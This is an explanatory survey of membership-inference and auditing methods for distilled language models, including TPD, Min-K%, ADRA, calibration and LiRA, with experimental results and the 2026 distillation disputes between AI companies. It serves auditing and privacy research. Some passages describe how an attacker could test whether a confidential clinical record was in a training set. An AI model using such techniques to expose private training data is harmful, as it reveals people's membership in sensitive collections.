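# Membership inference and auditing of training prompts in distilled language models

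## Distillation, training prompts and the membership question

Knowledge distillation trains one AI model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make small models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, describes it as a cheap way to move skills from a large teacher to a smaller student with little loss of performance.

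Distillation requires prompts, so a developer who wants a student model that is good at mathematics collects thousands of mathematics problems, and one who wants a medical assistant collects clinical questions. These collections cost money to assemble and often stay secret. Membership inference means trying to determine, from a finished model's behaviour, whether a particular item was in its training data. It is usually called auditing when the purpose is to check on a developer rather than attack one, though the techniques are largely the same. A prompt is a member if the developer used it in the training run under audit, and a non-member otherwise.

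### Next-token probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program then picks a token, either by sampling from these probabilities or by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding), adds it to the text and runs the model again. The complete response is called a trajectory.

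Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t of the response, and $y_{<t}$ the response tokens before it. Then $\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to $y_t$ after $x$ and $y_{<t}$.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.36. For a response of a thousand tokens, the product would be too small to work with, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is called the log-likelihood. In the example it is −0.105 − 0.693 − 0.223, or about −1.02 with natural logarithms. A log-likelihood is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text is under the model. Long responses have more negative terms than short ones, so many methods use the average per token, which here is −0.34.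 Perplexity, another common measure, is the exponential of that average with its sign flipped. Here it is about 1.41, and it would be 1 if every token had a probability of 1.

### Fixed-response distillation

In fixed-response distillation the teacher does all its writing before the student's training begins. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, set out the steps for teachers that write down their reasoning before they answer. Developers gather questions, run one or more strong models on each, and store the reasoning together with the final answer. They select and refine the responses, then fine-tune the student on what is left. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is the negative log-likelihood of the stored response:

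$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fixed}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. Each term shrinks as the student gives more probability to the teacher's token at that position. The sum covers only response tokens, so the student conditions on the prompt but is not trained to predict it. An auditor who has the prompt but not the response therefore lacks the text that training made more probable.

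### On-policy distillation

A student that practises only on the teacher's text meets a different situation in use, where it has to continue text of its own, errors included. On-policy distillation deals with this mismatch by having the student write during training ("policy" is the term from reinforcement learning for a model's rule for choosing its next output). One round goes like this:

1. The training program draws a prompt from the distillation set.
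2. The student, with its weights as they stand at that moment, samples a response.
3. The teacher receives the same prompt and, at each position, the same preceding tokens, and computes its own probabilities for the next token.
4. The program measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are at each position and adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer.

When the same prompt comes round again, the student has changed and will probably write something else.

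The distance in the fourth step is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens $v$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no", the student might assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the teacher 0.9 and 0.1. With the student as $P$ and the teacher as $Q$, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511. If an update moves the student to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence falls to 0.154. It reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical.

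Order matters. With the teacher as $P$ and the original student as $Q$, the same numbers give 0.368. Putting the student first (reverse KL) penalises it most heavily for favouring tokens that the teacher thinks unlikely, while putting the teacher first (forward KL) penalises it for neglecting tokens that the teacher favours. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Alignment*, write the on-policy loss in the reverse form:

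$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n}\right], \qquad d_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

$\pi_T$ is the teacher, $d_t$ is the divergence at position $t$, $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts from the distillation set and responses that the current student samples for them. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) gives the forward version.

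Part of the appeal of on-policy distillation is that it supplies a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers prompts itself and earns a reward when an automatic check passes, so a long chain of reasoning may produce a single right-or-wrong signal. However, on-policy distillation requires more access to the teacher than fixed-response distillation does. A developer who can only buy text from somebody else's model can use it for fixed-response distillation, but can't compute the KL loss above, which needs the teacher's probabilities.

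### The test and its three objects

Yang and colleagues state the membership question as a choice between two hypotheses about a candidate prompt $x$ and the set $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts that the developer used:

$$H_1: x \in \mathcal{D} \qquad\qquad H_0: x \notin \mathcal{D}$$

The auditor computes a score for the prompt from the information available from the models and labels the prompt a "member" if the score crosses a threshold. For most scores, a higher value suggests membership. Zhang and colleagues instead flag a question as a member when its score is low.

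A student model can do well on a prompt it never trained on, so good performance should not be treated as evidence of membership. A student trained on hundreds of quadratic equations will also improve on quadratic equations it never saw, an effect called cross-prompt generalisation. Yang and colleagues make this central to their account. A member prompt contributes directly to the updates, whereas the student's behaviour on a non-member changes only through what it learned from other prompts. Lu and colleagues raise the same difficulty, since training on other records of the same task can raise the same token probabilities. A useful membership score therefore has to detect an effect that training on similar prompts would not produce.

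Researchers have put the membership question to three different kinds of object, and results for one do not carry over to another.

In the simplest case, the candidate is a prompt alone. Fixed-response distillation trains the student on a stored response, but an outsider can hardly reconstruct it because sampling is random and developers filter and edit the results. The auditor has only the question from a training item that also contained a chain of reasoning and an answer, which Zhang and colleagues call partial availability. On-policy distillation makes the problem harder because the student generates a new response each time the prompt comes up, so there is no single target text.

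Lu and colleagues study membership for records that pair a prompt $x$ with a reference answer $r$. The developer includes the reference answer in the teacher's input but not in the student's. The teacher's probabilities at each position therefore depend on $r$, and the student moves towards them without ever training to write $r$ itself. The attacker knows both $x$ and $r$, which is more than the owner of a bare prompt knows, and wants to learn whether the pair was in the training set.

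The third object is text in the teacher's own training data. The student may never have been trained on this text in any form, but the teacher's outputs can still pass some trace of it to the student. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which distillation leaked membership information about the teacher's training data as well as the student's. A positive finding of this kind concerns the teacher's training run, perhaps at a different company, and does not show which prompts the student's developer used.

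### Who asks

A carefully built set of reasoning tasks can be valuable, and Yang and colleagues consider an owner of such private prompts who wants to know, after the fact, whether a provider distilled on them. People who run benchmarks worry about contamination. If the distillation set included test questions, the student's score on that test overstates its ability, and outsiders usually can't check because most distillation sets are unpublished.

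Others ask the membership question with worse intentions. Lu and colleagues give the example of a hospital-like setting in which a teacher uses confidential clinical annotations to supervise a student that receives only the case description. Someone who already knows a patient's case and its annotation could test whether that record was in a given institution's collection. The private information at risk is the record's presence in the collection, even if the student never reproduces any of the record's text.

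Some companies suspect competitors of distilling their models without permission, and in 2026 this became a diplomatic quarrel. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused companies and listed American models that the companies had allegedly distilled. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI tied a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for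 Moonshot but published no technical evidence for the attribution, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported that China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory's allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones. None of the three companies that Anthropic named had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, knew of no company rebuttal to the advisory's specific claims as of September 10. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that several outside researchers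 pointed to the lack of evidence in July, after US officials had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model for its Kimi K3.

Anthropic based its attribution on IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators, in some cases corroborated by industry partners. This evidence bears on who sent the prompts. A membership test addresses the separate question of whether a particular student model then trained on the responses, and the provider's own API logs are a natural list of candidates to test.

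### What the auditor can reach

Methods differ in what they need from the student:

- Text only: the auditor sends prompts and reads responses, as any customer can.
- Top-K probabilities: at each position the interface also returns the K most probable tokens with their probabilities, and keeps the rest back.
- Full probabilities: the interface returns the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which is enough to compute a KL divergence exactly.
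- Weights: the auditor has the model itself, can compute gradients and can train it further.

They also differ in which other models they need. Some compare the student after the training run (the later checkpoint) with the same student before it (the earlier checkpoint). Some need access to the teacher, again ranging from its text output to its full probabilities. Others need reference models, which the auditor trains in a similar way but without the candidate record.

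| Study | Candidate | Access to the student | Other models | Extra data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Question alone | Responses with token probabilities | None | None for the score itself, though someone must set the threshold |
| Yang and colleagues | Prompt alone | Full probabilities | Earlier checkpoint (full probabilities), teacher (full or top-K) | Known members of the same run and matched non-members |
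| Lu and colleagues | Prompt and reference answer | Sampled responses and the probability of any chosen token; text only in a separate test | Starting model, teacher, reference models | Similar records for training the reference models |

These requirements determine who could run each test. The auditor in Yang and colleagues' setting doesn't use weights or gradients, but needs the earlier checkpoint and a labelled sample of prompts from the run under audit. A cooperating provider can supply both. An outsider would have difficulty getting the labelled members, though the earlier checkpoint may be public if the developer started from a downloadable model. A company that suspects unauthorised distillation has full access to its own model, the alleged teacher, and also has the student's weights if the suspected student is open, as Moonshot's Kimi models are. It will usually lack the checkpoint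 from just before the distillation and any confirmed list of members.

### Measuring how well a test works

To evaluate a score, researchers run it on prompts whose status they know. Suppose they test five members and five non-members and rank all ten by score:

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
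| Member? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |

The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. There are 25 such pairs here. The top two members score higher than all five non-members, the members at 0.70 and 0.60 each score higher than four, and the member at 0.30 scores higher than two. The member therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.80. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

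An accusation requires a specific threshold, but the AUC is not tied to one. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that a threshold catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. With the threshold at 0.85, the test catches two of the five members and flags no non-members, so the TPR is 40% and the FPR is 0%. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 catches four members but wrongly flags one non-member, which raises the TPR to 80% and the FPR to 20%.

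Two tests can have the same AUC but different TPRs at a low FPR. Suppose a second test ranks one non-member first, then all five members, then the other four non-members. Each member ranks above four of the five non-members, so the AUC is again 0.80. But any threshold that flags a member also flags the top-ranked non-member, so the TPR at an FPR of 0% is 0%, compared with 40% for the first test. The first test is therefore much better for accusing a developer on the evidence of a few prompts. Neither measure gives the probability that a flagged prompt is a member, which also depends on how common members are among the prompts tested.

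Ten scores are too few to evaluate an attack at the strict thresholds that matter most in practice. With five non-members, each false positive raises the FPR by 20 percentage points. Lu and colleagues report the TPR at an FPR of 1% using 512 members and 512 non-members for each model they attack, and even then an FPR of 1% corresponds to only about five false positives.

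## Likelihood signals from known text and from the student's own answers

Membership tests for language models began with the expectation that a model would assign higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar text it was not. Researchers built several scores on this idea, mainly to detect whether a document was in a model's pretraining data, the large, general collection of text on which it is first trained. All of these scores require the auditor to supply the text. For a distillation prompt, the auditor usually has only the question, and on questions alone the scores do about as well as guessing. Zhang and colleagues therefore score the student's own answers, which works well on some distillation sets and poorly on others.

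### Scores from work on pretraining data

Let $w = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$ be the whole text under test. The simplest score is the loss, the average negative log-likelihood per token:

$$\mathrm{Loss}(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

Perplexity ranks texts in the same order as the loss, and a low value of either suggests a member.

Some texts have a low loss whether or not the model memorised them. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and looked for memorised text among those with the lowest perplexity. Much of what they found was trivial, such as one phrase repeated over and over or the numbers from 1 to 100. With two of their three ways of generating text, only 9% and 3% of the low-perplexity samples that they inspected were memorised. One of their remedies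 was to divide the loss by the number of bits that zlib, an ordinary compression program, needs to store the text:

$$\text{zlib ratio}(w) = \frac{\mathrm{Loss}(w)}{\text{bits after zlib compression}}$$

A repeated phrase compresses to almost nothing, so its ratio of loss to compressed size stays high even though the loss is low. A web address full of random characters hardly compresses at all, so a low loss on it is much better evidence that the model has seen it before. Another signal, the lowercase ratio, divides the perplexity of the text by the perplexity of the same text in lower case.

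Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, looked at individual tokens instead. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model did not expect, and they reasoned that a text from the training data would contain fewer. Their score, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable k% of tokens, the set $S_k$:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(w) = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{i \in S_k} \log \pi(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

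A high Min-K% score suggests that a text is a member. Suppose a text has ten tokens, eight with a probability of 0.9 and two with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02. With k at 20, Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the two least likely tokens and gives −3.45. If training had raised both probabilities to 0.3, the score would be −1.20, while the average over all ten tokens would move only from −0.78 to −0.33. Shi and colleagues chose 20 after trying values from 10 to 50, and it is still the common setting in work such as *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026).

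A low probability can mean different things in different places. After "my favourite colour is" several words are plausible, so none can have a very high probability, whereas after "the United States of" one word dominates. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, who are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues of the distillation work, correct for this by comparing each token with the alternatives at the same position. *Gap-K%* (2026), a paper on a later variant, gives the definitions:

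$$z_i = \frac{\log \pi(w_i \mid w_{<i}) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \mu_i = \sum_v \pi(v \mid w_{<i}) \log \pi(v \mid w_{<i})$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the mean log-probability of a next token sampled from the model, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation. Min-K%++ averages the lowest k% of the $z_i$. If the vocabulary has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the probable token has a $z$ of 0.33 and the improbable one −3. *Min-K%++* argues on theoretical grounds that likelihood training tends to turn training texts into local maxima of the model's distribution, so replacing one token of a training text should usually make the text less probable.

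Early results probably overstated how well these signals detect membership. Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K% and 0.67 for perplexity on WikiMIA, a benchmark they built from Wikipedia pages about events. The members were old pages, and the non-members described events after the start of 2023. A model can assign low probability to new names and topics regardless of what it trained on, so some of that AUC probably comes from the dates. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) used a harder variant that pairs different versions of the same articles. On Qwen2-7B, loss scored 0.46, Min-K% 0.45 and Min-K%++ 0.51.

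### With and without the response

Pretraining trains a model to predict every token of a document, but fixed-response distillation does not train the student to predict the question, so the question's likelihood changes only as a side effect.

To measure how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on S1, a set of 1,000 mathematics and science questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. They trained on 80% of the examples and kept the other 20% as non-members, which avoids the date problem in WikiMIA. They computed each score twice, once on the question alone and once on the question followed by the stored response.

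| Score | AUC, question alone | AUC, question and response | TPR at 1% FPR, question and response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.444 | 0.972 | 0.745 |
| Lowercase ratio | 0.435 | 0.998 | 0.970 |
| zlib ratio | 0.474 | 0.940 | 0.885 |
| Min-K% | 0.443 | 0.972 | 0.745 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.472 | 0.704 | 0.125 |

The student had clearly memorised a lot about the responses, but almost none of this showed in the likelihood of the questions. The pattern held across nine students of three sizes, trained on three datasets, where seven scores computed from the question alone gave AUCs between 0.433 and 0.574.

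An AUC of 0.444 is more likely due to how the questions happened to be split into members and non-members than to training making the member questions slightly less probable. With 200 questions on each side, chance moves an AUC by about 0.03 in either direction. Perplexity's AUC was also below 0.5, at 0.453, when Zhang and colleagues trained the student at a learning rate too low to teach it much, so the members were probably a little harder to predict from the start.

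Min-K%++ gains much less from the response than the simpler scores do. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this, but the formula suggests a reason. In the two-token example, raising the probable token from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers its $z$ from 0.33 to 0.10, because the score measures how far a token is above the average, and a nearly certain token is close to the average. Five passes over the same 800 examples make many tokens nearly certain, so the loss keeps falling, but Min-K%++ can fall too when it should rise for training data.

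Some auditors have the response. A company that suspects a competitor of distilling its model has logs of what its own model wrote. If it can also compute the student's probabilities on that text, the right-hand columns are closer to its situation than the left-hand ones. However, the experiment used the exact training text, and the competitor may have edited or filtered the responses. The logs would help less under on-policy distillation, since the student trains on responses it writes itself.

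### Token Probability Deviation

An auditor who has only the question can still ask the student to answer it. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a distilled student writes its answers to member questions with more tokens of probability close to 1, and writes more low-probability tokens when it answers questions it has not seen. Their score, Token Probability Deviation (TPD), measures how far the student falls short of complete certainty:

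1. Give the student the question and let it answer with greedy decoding.
2. Keep the first 300 tokens of the answer, with the probability that the student gave to each.
3. Subtract each probability from 1.
4. Raise each shortfall to the power 0.6.
5. Average the results.

In symbols, with $y_t$ now a token that the student has written:

$$\mathrm{TPD}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\max\big(0,\; \tau - \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)^{\alpha}$$

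The defaults are $M = 300$, $\tau = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. $E$ is the number of those tokens with a probability below $\tau$. At $\tau = 1$, this includes every token except those whose probability the software rounds up to exactly 1.

Two invented answers of four tokens each show the arithmetic:

| Token probabilities | Shortfalls | After the exponent | TPD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.90, 0.99 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.063, 0.096, 0.251, 0.063 | 0.12 |
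| 0.95, 0.70, 0.60, 0.99 | 0.05, 0.30, 0.40, 0.01 | 0.166, 0.486, 0.577, 0.063 | 0.32 |

The lower score, 0.12, suggests membership. The exponent gives small shortfalls more relative weight. A shortfall of 0.40 is forty times as large as one of 0.01, but after the exponent it counts only about nine times as much, so a single surprising word is less likely to dominate the score.

To use TPD, an auditor needs only greedy decoding and the probability of each chosen token, so an interface that returns just the most probable token and its probability is enough. Zhang and colleagues scored 1,000 questions in 38 seconds on four A100 chips.

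They still needed a threshold to classify questions by their scores, which they set using 50 known members (which an outsider would rarely have) and 50 known non-members. On 300 other S1 questions, the test correctly identified 81.5% of members and wrongly flagged 9.5% of non-members.

### Results on Qwen students

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 students with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (7B, 14B and 32B). Besides S1, they used LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems, and S1.1, another set of 1,000 examples. They trained each student for five passes over its training portion, and again split one dataset at random into members and non-members. The last three columns give the AUC of TPD.

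| Training set | Writer of the responses | Average tokens per example | 7B | 14B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | Gemini | 5,058 | 0.855 | 0.870 | 0.918 |
| LIMO | QwQ-32B and others | 7,126 | 0.694 | 0.671 | 0.728 |
| S1.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 10,038 | 0.617 | 0.562 | 0.649 |

The AUC of 0.918 is impressive for a score that uses neither the training response nor any other model. At a 1% FPR, the method identifies 47% of members. But on S1.1 it identifies 11% with a student of the same size, and with the 14B student its AUC is 0.562, about the same as the 0.558 from plain perplexity on the student's own answer.

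The drop from S1 to S1.1 must come from the responses, because the two sets share the same questions. Zhang and colleagues don't test which property of the responses causes it. Length is one candidate, since longer examples go with lower AUCs across the three sets, but three datasets are too few to settle it. The student's similarity to its teacher may also matter. Yin and colleagues distilled the same two sets into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and noted that its output resembles DeepSeek-R1's more closely than Gemini's. If the student already writes much like its teacher, training has less to change and may leave a weaker membership signal. The result on one teacher's responses doesn't reliably predict the result on another's, even when the prompts are identical.

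The signal may also weaken as the training set grows. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 7B student on 10,000 examples from OpenR1-Math-220k, a much larger public collection, TPD scored 0.665, against 0.618 for perplexity on the student's answers. On S1, however, increasing the training portion from 600 to 800 examples raised the AUC slightly.

How hard the developer trains makes a large difference. These are the AUCs for the 7B student on S1:

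| Setting varied | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes over the data (3, 4, 5) | 0.579 | 0.753 | 0.855 |
| Learning rate (0.000001, 0.00001, 0.0001) | 0.495 | 0.855 | 0.956 |

Training for two fewer passes removes most of the signal. Zhang and colleagues point out that five passes at the middle learning rate is a common recipe for small distillation sets, so their main results describe a realistic case. But if a developer used fewer passes or a lower learning rate, a negative TPD result is only weak evidence that a question was not in the training set. At the highest learning rate, even the questions carried some signal, with Min-K% on the question alone rising from 0.443 to 0.572.

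An ablation with the 32B student on S1 adds the parts of the score one at a time to show how each affects performance.

| Score | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average probability, first 1,000 tokens | 0.847 | 0.170 |
| Average probability, first 300 tokens | 0.903 | 0.290 |
| Average shortfall, first 300 tokens | 0.920 | 0.320 |
| With exponent 0.6 | 0.918 | 0.470 |
| With exponent 0.7 | 0.920 | 0.415 |

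Most of the gain in AUC comes from discarding everything after token 300. Switching from probability to shortfall adds a little, even though with $\tau$ at 1 the average shortfall is one minus the average probability and should rank the questions identically. The difference may come from $E$, which leaves out tokens whose probability rounds to exactly 1. The exponent doesn't improve the AUC, but it substantially raises the TPR at a low FPR. With 200 non-members, however, an FPR of 1% is only two questions, so one or two unusually confident answers among the non-members could shift that TPR considerably. Zhang and colleagues also explored the settings on this same student, so 0.918 probably overstates the method's performance a little.

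They report AUCs above 0.92 for Llama, Gemma and Mistral students on S1, and between 0.615 and 0.692 for Qwen students when the questions are paraphrased.

### Why the opening tokens matter most

Zhang and colleagues plotted token probabilities for 20 members and 20 non-members. The two groups separated clearly over the first 300 tokens but nearly coincided between positions 700 and 1,000.

The likely reason is that the student stops following the stored response. Training raised the probability of each teacher token in one context, the question followed by the teacher's preceding tokens. The student starts its answer in exactly that context. Once it chooses a different word, the rest of the answer follows text that never appeared in training, and what it memorised applies less and less. Even a small chance of departure at each token adds up quickly. If the student had a 1% chance of leaving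 the stored response for good at each token, it would still be following it 37% of the time after 100 tokens and less than 0.1% of the time after 700. This example overstates the loss, because real answers can drift back towards the teacher's text.

This also explains why greedy decoding helps. Sampling sometimes picks an improbable token, which lowers the measured certainty and can push the answer off the memorised text. With the 7B student on S1, the AUC fell from 0.855 under greedy decoding to 0.712 at temperature 0.3 and 0.679 at temperature 0.5 (temperature controls how readily sampling chooses less probable tokens). An auditor whose interface only allows random sampling therefore loses much of the signal.

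Memorisation of an answer's opening also depends on the kind of training. TPD scored 0.422 on pretraining data, which doesn't pair questions with responses, and 0.636 on a student fine-tuned on LIMA, a small set of ordinary instructions and replies.

### Detectors made for reinforcement learning

Scores that use a model's own answers existed before TPD. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raises the same difficulty, since there is no fixed text for the model to learn. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, looked for a different sign of contamination. When one line of reasoning keeps earning rewards, the model may settle on it and become less able to answer the question in any other way.

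Their method, Self-Critique, tests this directly. The model answers the question with greedy decoding. It then receives the question again together with its first answer and an instruction to solve the problem differently. For both answers, the auditor computes the entropy at each position:

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The score is the cosine similarity between the two sequences of entropies, multiplied by the ratio of the shorter answer's length to the longer's. A high score means the second attempt resembled the first, which suggests that the problem was in the training data. On two models trained with reinforcement learning, Self-Critique averaged AUCs of 0.70 and 0.64 over four sets of problems, while perplexity computed on the models'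 answers averaged 0.51 and 0.53.

On the nine distilled Qwen students, Self-Critique scored between 0.404 and 0.504. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference in training. Reinforcement learning narrows the range of reasoning a model produces, whereas fixed-response distillation makes particular tokens more likely after a particular question. The instruction to try again may add to the problem, because distillation never covered that context. Another entropy score from Tao and colleagues, which compares randomly sampled answers, reached 0.703 on S1 with the 32B student but fell to 0.437 on S1.1.

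The evidence on a second detector for reinforcement learning is more favourable. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) sample 32 answers to a question and measure the edit distance between every pair. This is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into the other, divided by the length of the longer answer. They take the distance from each answer to its nearest neighbour and average the ten smallest to get a score called Min-kNN Distance. A low score means that many answers are near-copies, which suggests that the question was in the training data. The method needs only text, and it works better at higher sampling temperatures, whereas TPD works better at lower ones.

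They tried it on OpenR1-Distill-7B, a public distilled model, and obtained an AUC of 0.76. Perplexity scored 0.70 and Self-Critique 0.65. These figures are hard to compare with those for the Qwen students because the members were 300 distillation prompts, while the non-members were 300 held-out evaluation problems from elsewhere, which may differ in difficulty and style. A harder problem tends to produce less certain and more varied answers whether or not the student trained on it. Self-Critique scored no better than chance on random splits, so its 0.65 here suggests that the choice of non-members accounts for part of the result. Zhang and colleagues didn't include Min-kNN Distance in their comparison, so its performance on a random split of distillation prompts is unknown.

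### Training the student to reveal its data

All the scores so far leave the student's weights alone. Yin and colleagues suspected that weights hold traces of training data that the ordinary outputs don't show, and that a little further training could bring them out. Their Active Data Reconstruction Attack (ADRA) goes like this:

1. The auditor splits the candidate text into a beginning and a continuation.
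2. A copy of the model receives the beginning and writes several continuations.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards those that share words and phrases with the true continuation.
4. After many rounds, the auditor samples again and measures how closely the new continuations match the true one.

The extra training is meant to make members easier to reproduce than non-members, but it could simply teach the model the candidate text, which would make everything look like a member. Yin and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing each attempt with eight possible continuations, the true one and seven from other candidates, and rewarding the best match, whichever it is. In one test, they replaced reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on the candidates, and detection got worse as training went on.

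ADRA requires far more than TPD does. The auditor needs the student's weights, the complete candidate text and a separate training run, so someone who has only a list of questions can't use it. Yin and colleagues used a machine with eight H200 chips, and their distillation experiments took 200 rounds with 16 attempts per question.

Its best-known distillation result is an AUROC of 98.4% on a student trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, though the paper's text gives 97.0%. On a student trained on Gemini's reasoning, the AUROC was 85.2%. Sampling continuations without further training already gave 90.4% and 80.8%, respectively.

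However, this test measures whether ADRA can identify which teacher's response the student learned from, not whether a prompt was in the distillation set. Yin and colleagues took questions that both teachers had answered, trained the student on one teacher's answers, and used the other teacher's answers to the same questions as non-members. Every question in the test was therefore a member, and a student that had only picked up DeepSeek-R1's general style could reveal much of what ADRA needed. The result is useful for identifying which model served as the teacher, but it can't be read as an improvement on TPD's 0.918 because the two tests measure different things.

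Their experiment with olympiad mathematics is a closer comparison. They fine-tuned Tulu2-7B, an open model built on Llama2-7B, on problems with worked solutions, and split members from non-members at random. ADRA scored 67.1%, and a version that also uses an ordinary likelihood score as a starting guess scored 70.5%. Plain loss scored 53.7%. Subtracting the loss of Llama2-7B on the same text, which takes no further training, scored 70.3%.

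## Comparison with models that never saw the record

Subtracting another model's loss helped in the olympiad experiment because some problems are easier to predict than others, whether or not the model was trained on them. Many attacks correct for this by comparing the student with reference models, which were not trained on the candidate record. For on-policy distillation, this comparison raises the average AUC from little better than guessing to 0.875. However, it requires the attacker to repeat the developer's training run several times.

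### Difficulty calibration

Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, gave the correction its name. Take any membership score $s$, compute it for the audited model, and subtract its average over $K$ reference models:

$$s^{\text{cal}}(x) = s_{\text{audited}}(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k}(x)$$

Suppose the score is the average log-probability per token. A routine text that was not in the training data scores −0.5 under both the audited model and the reference models. An unusual text that was in the training data scores −1.8 under the audited model and −2.2 under the reference models. The raw scores rank the non-member above the member. Calibration subtracts the reference score from the audited model's score, giving 0 for the non-member and 0.4 for the member, so the member correctly ranks first.

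On image classifiers, Watson and colleagues found that calibration raised the AUC of the loss from 0.676 to 0.731 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, but lowered it from 0.911 to 0.903 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) gives one reason calibration can do harm. Calibration raises the scores of some non-members that the plain loss would have correctly rejected because their losses are medium or large.

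### LiRA, RMIA and InfoRMIA

An average over reference models ignores how much those models disagree. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, take the spread into account. Their Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) uses two groups of models, one trained with the candidate and one without:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}, \qquad \phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

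Here $p$ is the probability that the audited model assigns to the correct answer, and $\phi$ rescales it so that its distribution is close to normal. $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density, with each group's mean and variance. A ratio above 1 means the audited model looks more like the models that saw the candidate than those that didn't.

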